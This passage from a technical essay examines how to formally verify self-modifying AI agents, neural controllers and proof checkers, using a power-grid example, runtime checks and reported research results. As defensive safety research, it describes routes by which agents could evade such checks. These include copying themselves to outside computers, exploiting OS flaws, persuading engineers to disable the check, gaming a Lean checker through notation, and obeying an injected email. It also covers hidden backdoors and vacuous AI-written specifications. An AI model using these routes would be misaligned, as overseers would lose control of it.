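One practical response is to let the AI system change its tools, its plans and perhaps its successors, but not the gate or the rules that determine what the gate accepts. The gate is still incomplete, because Theorem 1 applies to every fixed gate, but the designers have to establish its soundness only once, and no later update can remove it. Gumbau Mezquita describes a related option, in which the designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications. His theorem then need not apply, because there may be no permitted change that turns a safe system into an unsafe one.

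*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind from Amazon, which runs AI agents that can write new programs and add them to their own tools. A human sets the original permissions. When an agent starts, the software gives it a token for each permission it has, such as access to a particular folder or to the network, and every operation that affects the outside world requires the right token. A new program must declare which tokens it needs, and it runs with no more authority than the agent already had. An agent can create other agents, but it cannot give them more authority at creation than it has, and it cannot extend its own authority.

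Eisenach and colleagues wrote the software in Lean and proved several of these properties about the code that runs. One theorem shows that an admitted program directly uses only approved building blocks. The guarantee still relies on parts that are trusted rather than proved, including the part of Lean that translates source code into its internal form. The build process, rather than a theorem, prevents agents from forging tokens.

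L3M limits what an agent's programs can affect, whatever they compute. This avoids a weakness in lists of approved tools. Franco and Gershenson point out that such a list gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, because an agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data. But L3M's limit is enough for safety only if everything the permissions allow is safe. For example, an agent with permission to control power stations could still write a program that controls them badly.

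A fixed top level may also allow more self-improvement than its designers intended. A powerful trained model might develop better ways of reasoning in its memory, or in notes it writes for later use, without changing anything the gate protects. To rule out harm from this, the designers would need to limit the effects of everything below the top level, or prove something about how the model learns.

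The other response is to have people outside the automated loop make some of the decisions. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, since such a gate is not a computable procedure that always halts. They call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". People may still misjudge some changes, but they can bring in evidence that the loop lacks, such as measurements from the real grid or a test that runs far beyond the usual time limit. They can also leave a difficult case undecided and keep the old system running while they look for more evidence.

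Either response can rule out useful changes to the gate itself. If the grid operator keeps her proof checker fixed, she has to reject the faster one the AI system proposed, even if it is sound.

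## What must be proved when the output is a trained model with fixed weights

The grid operator first requested a controller with fixed weights. Apart from a plan, this is the easiest proposal to approve. The network learns nothing after approval and always turns the same measurements into the same commands. The operator only has to establish what those commands do to the grid, so the tiling problem does not arise. This is still hard because the claim covers a year of commands in every state the grid might reach.

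### A certificate for the controller

Suppose the grid has five stress levels, from 0 (normal) to 4 (blackout), and each equipment fault raises the level by one. Under every dynamics in the world model, each four-second step has at most one fault, and the chance of a fault is at most one in a thousand, whatever happened in earlier steps. In a step without a fault, the controller's command lowers the level by one, or keeps it at 0 if it is already there.

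A certificate that only bounds the chance of leaving a safe region cannot work here. At the edge of any such region, a single fault takes the grid outside. That has a chance of up to one in a thousand per step, far above the 1.3 in 100 billion that the operator needs. A better certificate gives every state s a number V(s), which measures how close the grid is to a blackout. For some small number c, it must meet three conditions:

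- V(s) is never negative.
- V(s) is at least 1 in every blackout state.
- From every other state, and under every dynamics in the world model, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s) + c.

If the grid starts in state s₀, it follows that

P(blackout within T steps) ≤ V(s₀) + cT.

To see why, suppose the grid freezes at the moment a blackout occurs. The expected value of V rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most V(s₀) + cT. V is at least 1 if there has been a blackout and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of a blackout is at most the expected value of V.

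When c is 0, mathematicians call V a supermartingale. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) uses this version, in which V(s) is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. The grid needs a positive c because faults never stop, and in this model a grid that ran forever would eventually black out.

The proposer submits c = 8 × 10⁻¹² and the following values.

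| Stress level | V | Highest expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3984 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.016 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.008 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.001004 |
| 4 (blackout) | 1 | – |

At level 3, for example, a fault causes a blackout, where V is 1, and otherwise the grid returns to level 2. The expected value is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000004, or about 0.001004, which is below 0.002. The expected value rises only at level 0, and by less than c. Over the year's 7,884,000 steps, the probability of a blackout is therefore at most about 0.000063, which is within the operator's limit of 0.0001.

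Checking this takes a few multiplications. The checker doesn't have to follow the grid through the year, because the third condition concerns one step at a time. Finding the values takes more work. Here each value is 500 times the one below it. With a factor of 1,000, the third condition would fail at levels 2 and 3. With a factor of 100, the proposer would need a larger c, and the bound of about 0.8% would be far too weak.

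The table leaves out the hardest part of the proof, which is showing that the network's command lowers the stress level for every combination of demand and line loads that can occur at levels 1 to 3.

### Certificates that are themselves networks

Real grid states vary continuously, so no table can list V for every state. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains this network on samples of the system's behaviour, then uses a separate procedure to verify the conditions over whole regions of states. One example is a pendulum that a neural controller balances upright.

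Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verified that controllers reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states with probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Probabilities this high are hard to verify because V must rise very steeply between safe and unsafe states. A common way to verify V is to test it at closely spaced points and use a limit on its slope to cover the gaps, so a steeper V needs more points. Using the logarithm of V helps because it rises less steeply. In the grid example, V rises by a factor of more than 60 billion, but its logarithm rises by the same modest amount at each level.

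Even so, the number of points grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points, six require a trillion, and twelve require 10²⁴. Checking may take much less computation than finding and still take too much for a regional grid with thousands of variables.

Another approach computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach, and it needs no V. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four such tools analysed 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The largest systems had 12 state variables. One was a drone whose controller had three layers of 64 neurons, and the tool CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of its flight. For a spacecraft that had to obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, CORA could prove nothing because the set it computed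 grew too large. A year of grid operation is far beyond this approach, which is why a condition on single steps is useful.

A proposer can make a network much faster to verify by changing how it is trained. In the same competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the ordinary way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. An AI system that has to get its controllers through a gate could train them this way from the start.

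### What current tools can prove about networks

The best evidence on verifying networks in isolation comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit, and a claim that the output meets a certain condition for every input in a certain region. The leading tools compute upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value over that region. If these bounds are too loose to prove the claim, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

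In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 30 benchmarks with 553 networks. The winning tool in the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks follow.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
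|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The power-flow benchmark is the closest to the operator's problem. Its networks predict how to run a power system for a given pattern of demand. The claim is that for every demand pattern close to a known one, the prediction violates physical limits by no more than a set tolerance. The operator needs a similar claim for her one-step condition, but it must cover every demand pattern in her world model. The image classifier's 138 million parameters are also less impressive because each claim covers only small changes to one picture. Another benchmark requires its claims to hold in every state of a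 system, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of benchmarks rose from 25 to 30 in a year, but the largest network stayed the same. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as that network. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The transformer benchmark's designers deliberately kept its networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

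The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries in 2026, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. On the transformer benchmark, one tool reported proofs of all 200 claims, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a tool that wrongly reported proofs could also have scored well, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems that had counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second overall and gave no incorrect answers. If an untrusted AI system wrote such a tool for a gate, the operator would want certificates for the tool's verdicts. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

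Many tools model exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a claim on one kind of hardware and satisfied it on another. A gate's proof should therefore cover the rounded arithmetic of the computer that will run the controller, or leave a margin for rounding error.

### Using explanations to shorten proofs

An explanation of how a network works might make much larger proofs manageable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, in which a program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A faithful explanation leads to a shorter proof and a higher minimum. The explanation can come from an untrusted source, since a wrong one only weakens the guarantee.

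*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the method on single-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. A proof can run the network on every list without explaining how it works, but this takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers found shorter proofs by using what they understood about the network. The main obstacle was the behaviour that their explanation treated as noise. A worst-case proof has to assume that these small errors add up in the most harmful way, so the guarantee quickly becomes weak.

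The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. Those estimates may be good enough for measuring accuracy, but they are poorly suited to a gate, because an untrusted proposer could choose a network whose errors do add up.

### When the model is general-purpose

A grid controller reads measurements with known ranges, while a language model can receive any text. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but it requires an exact description of them. A few inequalities can describe all grid states at stress level 2, but nobody has a comparable formula for all requests for medical advice.

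The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show the problem on a small scale. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Each claim covers the smallest box of such lists that contains a chosen set of rewordings of one sentence. The box may include lists that correspond to no sentence and exclude rewordings that nobody thought of. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

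The specification also becomes harder to write. Instruments can detect a blackout on the grid, but a general assistant affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers. The specification therefore has to define harm to people, and the world model has to predict what readers will do. Instructions for opening a lock can help a locksmith or a burglar, so testing the text alone cannot settle whether it is safe to send. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist and a definition is sometimes possible for a particular context.

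A general model may also plan, meaning its weights carry out a search for outputs that lead to some result. Such a network could behave well on every input anyone has examined and differently on a rare one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, a hidden backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. If no fast program can tell clean networks from networks with such a backdoor, no fast, sound verifier can approve more than a tiny share of the clean ones from their weights alone. To approve more, a verifier would need extra information from whoever trained the network, such as a certificate. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the proposer.

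### Proving each answer instead of the model

For some tasks, the gate can avoid proving anything about the network. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, which may ask several rounds of questions. People design the verifier by hand for one task, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
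- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability above a small number s.

Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works. The model's ability to convince the verifier, however, is measured only on average over inputs. A model is β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β when inputs are drawn from a given distribution. Its answers on that distribution are then correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

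In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each result. Such a proof can be short. For example, 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 because it divides both and 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must therefore also divide 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. According to a summary of the paper, the model proved 96% of its answers when trained with one of the methods.

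Soundness on every input is the valuable part for a gate, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained or which inputs it receives. But when an answer is rejected, the user gets no answer. If the grid controller failed to prove 4% of its commands, the grid would have no approved command 315,360 times a year. These failures might also cluster during storms, which are rare in the training data and are when the commands matter most.

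A more basic limit is that the verifier needs a formal definition of a correct answer. Amit and colleagues note that their theory covers any problem a computer can decide with a reasonable amount of memory, but they leave open which practical tasks qualify. A correct answer can also be harmful, and a series of answers can do damage that no single answer would do alone.

The function V offers a way around this last problem for the grid. The gate could accept a command from the main network only with a proof that it raises the expected value of V by at most c, and otherwise use a command from a simple backup controller. If the backup always meets the same condition, every command that reaches the grid meets it, and the bound on blackouts holds for the whole year. Only the backup needs a proof in advance, so the main network could have a trillion parameters. This works because V already accounts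 for the later effects of each command, and nobody knows how to write such a function for a general assistant's answers.

### When the guarantee lapses

A proof about a controller applies to one exact set of weights. Further training produces a different function, and so does rounding the weights to make the network run faster. The old certificate may still work for the new network, but the operator has to run the checker again to find out.

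New connections can also void the guarantee, even if the network itself does not change. If the operator lets the controller send price signals to car chargers, its outputs will have effects that the proof does not cover. If the controller were given tools to store notes or run programs, it would become an agent, which requires a different proof.

The surroundings can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a good safety record. Once people are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the record is then no longer a reliable guide to the car's safety. The researchers argue that developers should assume such changes will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. A formal proof has the same weakness if its world model omits the change.

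In the grid example, suppose ageing equipment doubles the chance of a fault to one in 500 per step. A blackout requires the stress level to rise four times, so its probability grows about sixteenfold, to roughly 13 in 100,000 a year. This exceeds the operator's limit, so no certificate could prove that the grid meets it. She would probably notice in time, because she would see about 43 faults a day instead of 22. A storm that brought down four lines in the same four seconds would give no such warning, and her world model excludes that possibility.

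## What must be proved when the output is an agent that acts and builds further agents

The grid operator's AI system also proposed an agent that would keep designing new controllers as wind farms and power lines change the grid. The operator cannot certify those controllers before deciding whether to approve the agent, because they do not exist yet.

She could try to prove that all of the agent's future behaviour is safe. She would then have to establish how the agent decides that a new controller is good enough, and prove that it never decides this wrongly. If the agent searches for proofs in the gate's own theory T, she faces the tiling problem. If it uses a method it learned in training, she has to verify a large neural network that plans, which no current tool can do.

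Alternatively, she can leave the agent's reasoning alone and put a check between the agent and the grid. She then proves that every effect of the agent must pass the check, and that nothing that passes can take the grid out of a safe set of states. The standard is just as high, because the proof still covers every later effect, including those of successors, but it depends only on facts about the check, the grid and the connections between them.

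### An invariant that holds for any agent

Let I be the set of safe states. The operator has to establish the following:

1. The grid starts in I.
2. If the grid is in I and the check permits an action, then every state that the world model allows next is also in I.
3. Every effect that the agent has on the grid is an action that the check permitted.

The grid therefore never leaves I. It starts in I, and whenever it is in I, the check permits only actions that keep it there at the next step.

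This proof doesn't refer to the agent, so it holds even if the agent is a random number generator, a system much smarter than the operator, or one whose goal is a blackout. If the agent builds a successor, the commands of that successor and of everything it builds also reach the grid only through the check. The operator therefore never needs to assume that whatever the successor proves is true, which is the premise that caused the tiling problem.

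The grid keeps changing while the agent computes its next action, and the grid still needs a command when the check rejects one. So the design also needs a fallback that runs whenever the agent has no permitted action, and the operator has to prove that the fallback also keeps the grid in I.

For a small example, suppose that under every dynamics in the world model, supply falls short of demand by at most 600 megawatts. Batteries can cover such a shortfall at once, and a gas-fired station can take over after a ten-minute start. Let E be the energy in the batteries, in megawatt-hours, and m the number of minutes the station still needs, which is 10 when it is off and 0 when it is running. A shortfall of 600 megawatts drains 10 megawatt-hours a minute, so the operator takes I to be the set of states in which

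E ≥ 10m.

The check permits a command only if this inequality will still hold when the next command is due, four seconds later, even with the largest possible shortfall. Otherwise, the fallback starts the station. Each minute of the fallback drains at most 10 megawatt-hours and brings the station one minute closer to running, so the inequality holds until the station can cover the shortfall.

An agent that sold stored energy whenever the price was high would do no visible harm at first. The check stops it from selling when about 100 megawatt-hours are left in storage, because with less than that, a fault at the wrong moment could cause a blackout. A real grid needs a much longer condition that includes line loads and voltages, but the argument has the same form.

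With such a check, the agent can install new controllers without asking the operator. Certifying a controller takes six hours, but checking a command takes only a little arithmetic, so the operator can check every command instead of certifying every controller. If the agent installs a bad controller, the check will reject many of its commands, and the operator will burn more gas than necessary. The invariant protects her from blackouts, but it doesn't ensure that the agent does its job well.

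### Keeping a way back

The battery check is a small example of an established design called the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version in which an unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to violate a safety limit, a switch hands control to a verified backup.

The fast verifier that Dalrymple would run alongside the main network follows a variant of this design. Before each action, it must certify that the backup will very probably still be able to return the system to a safe region afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this in time, the backup takes over. The backup can recover at that point because the verifier checked this before the previous action. The invariant is that the backup can recover from the current state, and Dalrymple notes that an inductive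 proof can certify the whole arrangement. A slow verifier makes the system less useful but no less safe, which matters when an untrusted proposer may deliberately send actions that are hard to check.

The backup doesn't have to be trustworthy either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the backup with checks that run during operation. Some designs of this kind compute recovery paths during operation, and the system can return at any time to the latest path found to be safe. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft. The aircraft provably never collide, even though the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands. For a gate, this means an untrusted AI system could supply the backup as well as the main controller.

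A design that relies on a backup controller works only if there is a safe condition to return to. Engineers know such conditions for aircraft and power grids, but an agent can take actions that a backup controller can't undo, such as sending a message that someone has already read.

### Where the tiling problem returns

The difficulty of proving that the check keeps the grid in I depends on how the check produces its verdicts. The battery check does arithmetic, so the operator can show that it works by proving a theorem about a short program and the world model. T can prove this theorem in much the same way that it can prove that a sorting program sorts.

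Suppose she prefers a more flexible check that permits any command that comes with a proof in T that the command is safe, meaning it keeps the grid in I. To show that this check works, she again needs the reflection principle for T, limited to claims about safety. Löb's theorem prevents any useful T from proving this limited principle. T can prove that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, because that is a fact about a program, but it cannot prove that every safety claim with a valid proof is true.

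The flexible check may still be safe, because it permits a command only when T has proved that command safe. But T can't prove, before the agent starts, that every permitted command will be safe. The operator can prove this in a stronger theory, which adds to T the axiom that T's theorems about safety are true.

She has to do this only once, however many generations of agents follow. Every generation sends its proofs to the same check, and no agent has to vouch for another, so the generations don't use up levels of stronger theories.

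The same problem arises when an agent that acts only on proofs in T wants to set up a second check of this kind, say for successors that will run a neighbouring grid. The agent would need to prove the reflection principle in T. If the second check does arithmetic instead, the agent needs only an ordinary theorem, which it can prove.

A check that accepts certificates can still have an ordinary correctness theorem if the certificates can express only a limited kind of claim. The certificate for the fixed-weight controller was essentially a list of numbers that had to satisfy certain inequalities. T can prove once that any controller with such numbers meets the bound on blackouts, however the proposer found them. This seems the best choice for most gates, because the proposer can put all its skill into the search and the operator doesn't have to assume anything about T's theorems in general.

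### An AI that may output anything

Researchers have built working checks of both kinds. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses one that computes its verdicts. It describes a verification of PocketFlow, a small framework that lets language models act through tools, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body and specifies only the type of value it returns, so the proof has to cover every action of that type, in any order.

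PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run for at most a fixed number of steps. An action that breaks the policy has no effect.

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple, abstract one and a detailed one that follows the program's actual operation. Dafny proves by induction that the abstract description never violates the policy. It then proves that the two descriptions start in matching states and that every step of the detailed one matches a step of the abstract one, so the policy holds for both. Each part of the program took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify.

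Moon and Varshney argue that this guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems become more capable, because the proof already covers every action that the interface can express. For the same reason, it covers any agent that the AI builds inside the framework. The trusted base consists of the policy, the link between the formal descriptions and real events, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into typed actions. It doesn't include the AI, its training or its prompts. The guarantee also depends on the agent having no way to affect the world except through the interface.

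AI models wrote the formal descriptions and the proofs, and in one test this went wrong. The researchers gave the models a template of safety properties, but it had no field for the important effects of one of the two test programs. When the models could see that program's code, they left the nearest field empty, so the safety property was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof still passed Dafny and three further tests that the researchers had designed to catch worthless specifications.

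When the models had to write the property without seeing the code, they recorded the program's effects under the template's names, and the property was nontrivial. So an operator who receives a verified check from an AI system should test whether the check ever rejects anything.

### Actions that carry their own proofs

A fixed rule that is simple enough to compute will usually reject some safe actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 2,000 euros on three hotel nights. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps the agent within budget, but it also rules out one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost only 1,900.

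In their system, the agent may take any action if it supplies a Lean proof that the agreed constraints will still hold. A program called the Airlock holds the money and documents, checks each proof, and carries out the action if the proof is valid. The Airlock also writes the statement the agent must prove. This precaution is necessary because agents have cheated another Lean system, as Ciliberto and colleagues report, by changing its notation so that a proof of something trivial looked like a proof of the required statement.

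The statement to be proved covers every state of the world consistent with what the agent can see. From each of these states, the constraints must hold throughout the action, for any tool behavior that its model allows. The proof must also show that the model covers the action. Otherwise, the agent could propose an action that the model leaves out, and the statement would be trivially true.

In the worked example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both parties chose, and this hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking meets the contract. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the family's passport to an unknown address. It tries to comply, but cannot prove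 that the address belongs to the consulate. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the agent's conflict of interest or the malicious email.

Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. A proof must state how many rounds of waiting it allows for and show that the action will still be acceptable after that many rounds. In each round, the Airlock runs a control routine that waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The designers prove in advance that this routine preserves the constraints.

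Another example concerns an agent that runs computing jobs within a budget B. If b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the jobs can add to it, and h the time needed to stop them, the contract requires

b + rh ≤ B.

This has the same purpose as the battery condition, since the agent can never spend the money it needs to shut down safely. If the budget is 1,000 euros, jobs cost up to 60 euros an hour and a shutdown takes half an hour, the agent must keep the last 30 euros for the shutdown.

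The main theorem is that the constraints hold at every moment, for any agent and any sequence of requests and proofs. It assumes, among other things, that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's records match the world, and that whatever the proof checker accepts is true. Ciliberto and colleagues call the last assumption "sound checking" and do not try to prove it. It amounts to a reflection principle for the checker's logic, plus the claim that the checker has no relevant bugs. They formalised their framework in Lean, and the Airlock accepts Lean proofs, so a proof in Lean could not have replaced this assumption. The people who sign the contract need grounds outside the system for trusting the checker, as the grid operator does when she relies on a stronger theory.

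Requiring several independent checkers to accept each proof can reduce the risk of bugs, since only one of them needs to be sound. This doesn't help if the logic they share is inconsistent. Researchers have verified a checker for the proof system Rocq in Rocq itself, but they had to assume that computations in its logic always end. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, which a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove about itself.

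The theorem covers successors that stay inside the Airlock, because "the agent" includes any process that the AI starts. Ciliberto and colleagues leave resource sharing and subcontracting between agents to a second paper. Those cases need constraints on the agents' combined total. If an agent hires two others and each proves only that its own spending stays below 2,000 euros, the two can together spend nearly 4,000.

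### How risk adds up

The same problem arises with probabilities. If the operator approves 1,000 controllers, each with a proof that it causes a blackout with probability at most one in 10,000, the probability of at least one blackout is bounded by 10%. That bound is only slightly pessimistic, since the true figure is about 9.5% if the failures are independent and each has the full probability. After 10,000 approvals, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

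To stay within a fixed risk budget without knowing how many approvals will follow, the operator can give each approval a smaller allowance than the one before. If the total is one in 10,000, the first allowance can be one in 20,000 and each later one half the previous, so that their sum never exceeds the total. But these allowances soon become too small for any real controller to meet. They shrink much more slowly if approval number k gets the total divided by k(k + 1). The first n allowances then add up to n/(n + 1) of the total, which is always less than the whole.

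| Approval | Allowance if each is half the last | Allowance if the divisor is k(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 100th | 1 in 10³⁴ | 1 in 101 million |
| 1,000th | 1 in 10³⁰⁵ | 1 in 10 billion |

The total holds even if the agent chooses each proposal after seeing how the earlier ones turned out, as long as each bound is valid given everything that has happened so far. But if the operator relies on a statistical test that passes an unsafe controller once in 10,000 times, an agent that submits 10,000 unsafe controllers will get one through on average. She therefore has to give every attempt an allowance, including those that fail the test.

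For risks that grow with time, she doesn't need to count approvals. If every controller meets the fixed-weight controller's condition, that the expected value of V rises by at most c per step, it doesn't matter which one is running at a given step, so the bound for the year is still about 0.000063 whether the agent installs one controller or 1,000. A successor can use a different function in place of V, provided that the new function's value at the switch is no higher than the old one's and its c is no larger.

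The bound still grows with time, which is one reason to approve an agent only for a limited period. For a single day of 21,600 steps, the bound is about one in 5.8 million. Over 365 daily approvals it still adds up to 0.000063, but renewing the approval each day lets the operator use what she has learned. A proof for tomorrow can rely on tomorrow's weather forecast and on the equipment that is working now, while a proof for a year has to allow for every kind of weather. If the demand patterns turn out to be wrong, she can correct them before the next approval.

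The time limit has to apply to everything the agent has started, or a successor could keep running after the approval expires. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time. A similar method for software is a lease, a permission that lapses unless the gate renews it. When a lease lapses, the fallback has to take over, because the grid always needs a controller.

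None of these totals includes the chance that the world model is wrong, and a single storm of a kind the model omits can cause whichever controller is running to fail.

### Effects that bypass the check

The invariant argument also fails if the agent can affect the world without going through the check. Moon and Varshney say this could happen through direct access to files or the network, hardware faults, or operating system flaws. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give programs privileges they should not have and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, so that a program that bypasses the check still faces another barrier.

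Some ways around a check are part of the agent's normal operation. Ciliberto and colleagues note that if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, every request to the model reveals to that company what the agent has seen. This happens even if every action has a valid proof.

### Harms that no single step reveals

Many harms build up over a series of actions that each look acceptable. If the check can count the harm, the designer can include the history of actions in the state. The check can then track total spending, as with the hotel budget, or which documents each recipient already has, and reject the action that would go over the limit.

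Other harms are much harder to record. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee because the check covers only the agent's actions and their arguments, not what its messages mean. An agent with permission to write to the grid's engineers could send a hundred reasonable messages and gradually persuade them to switch off the check. To rule this out, the operator would need a world model that predicts how the engineers will respond, or would have to stop the agent from writing to them.

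### Successors that run elsewhere

The argument covers successors only if their effects must also pass the check. An agent that can send files to an outside computer might send a program, perhaps a copy of itself. The check applies to the transfer but not to what the program does afterwards. The transfer is safe only if everything the program might do is safe, and nobody can prove that for a capable program on a computer with an internet connection.

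The check could block outgoing programs, but programs are hard to tell from other data, since a text document can contain instructions that another AI system will follow. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking chips would move the check to the receiving computer, but only if that computer had such a chip.

It is easier to limit what the agent can express. If the grid agent can output only a few numbers every four seconds, and the receiving equipment uses them only as power settings, the agent has no practical way to start a program elsewhere. At the other extreme, Moon and Varshney warn against including a general command line, which has the same weakness as an interpreter on a list of approved tools. An agent that develops software for other people needs something close to a general command line, so the check may have to cover the computers where its software will run.

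## What must be proved when the output changes the verifier

In the previous section, the check stayed fixed while the agents behind it changed. The grid operator could also choose never to change her proof checker, but the AI system has offered one that would examine a controller in ten minutes instead of six hours. The proof she should ask for depends on what the patch changes. It may check proofs in the same theory faster, add axioms so that the checker accepts more statements, or replace something beneath the checker, such as the compiler or the chip.

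### A faster checker for the same theory

Call the current checker Old and the proposed one New. Old accepts only full proofs in the theory T, with every step written out. New might accept shorter certificates that skip routine steps. The condition to prove is that

whenever New accepts a certificate for a statement φ, there is some proof of φ that Old would accept.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call this the fidelity claim. The proof for Old only has to exist. Nobody has to write it out, and it might be far too long to store. The statement φ also has to be the same for both checkers. If New accepted a proof that the probability of a blackout is at most one in a thousand as a proof that it is at most one in ten thousand, the claim would be false.

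Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof. Here □φ again means "T proves φ", so Old would accept some proof of φ. The tiling problem arose because an agent needed T to prove □φ → φ. The fidelity claim is only that if New accepts a certificate for φ, then □φ, which doesn't require φ to be true. The claim could hold even if T had a false axiom, since New would then accept a false statement only if Old would accept it too.

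If New is an exact copy of Old, the fidelity claim amounts to "if □φ, then □φ", which T proves immediately. But an agent that acts on its own proofs in T has no such easy argument for approving a copy of itself.

The last step, going from □φ to letting a controller run, depends on the operator's own belief in T, as in Weaver's remedy for the assistant that only proves theorems.

Fidelity protects soundness but not completeness. A checker that rejects everything meets the condition, and Davis and Myreen remark that installing one would be safe but useless. In a gate it could also do harm, because it would reject the proof needed to replace it. The operator should therefore also ask for a proof that New accepts everything Old accepts, or keep Old available as a second way to approve changes.

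### The eleven levels of Milawa

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctoral thesis, can replace its own proof checker. Its kernel is a 1,700-line Lisp program, and the first 800 lines are a simple proof checker called Level 1. The "switch" command installs a different checker only if the current one has already accepted a proof of the new one's fidelity claim.

Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts. One, for example, turns "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. For each shortcut, Davis wrote a function that produces the basic steps it replaces, and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. The fidelity claim follows because every shortcut in a Level 2 proof could be expanded into basic steps. Even for these modest additions, the proof involved 4,188 theorems and filled 1.7 gigabytes.

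The original plan was to verify the whole prover with Level 1 proofs, but those proofs grew too large. Level 2 allows shorter proofs, which made it practical to verify Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. The Level 11 "checker" is really a theorem prover, since one step of a Level 11 proof can stand for a series of automated procedures. To compare the levels, Davis and Myreen had Milawa prove the same moderately difficult result at each one.

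| Level | What it adds | Proof size (million memory cells) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to construct | – |
| 2 | Simple logical shortcuts | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining procedures | 27 | 163 |

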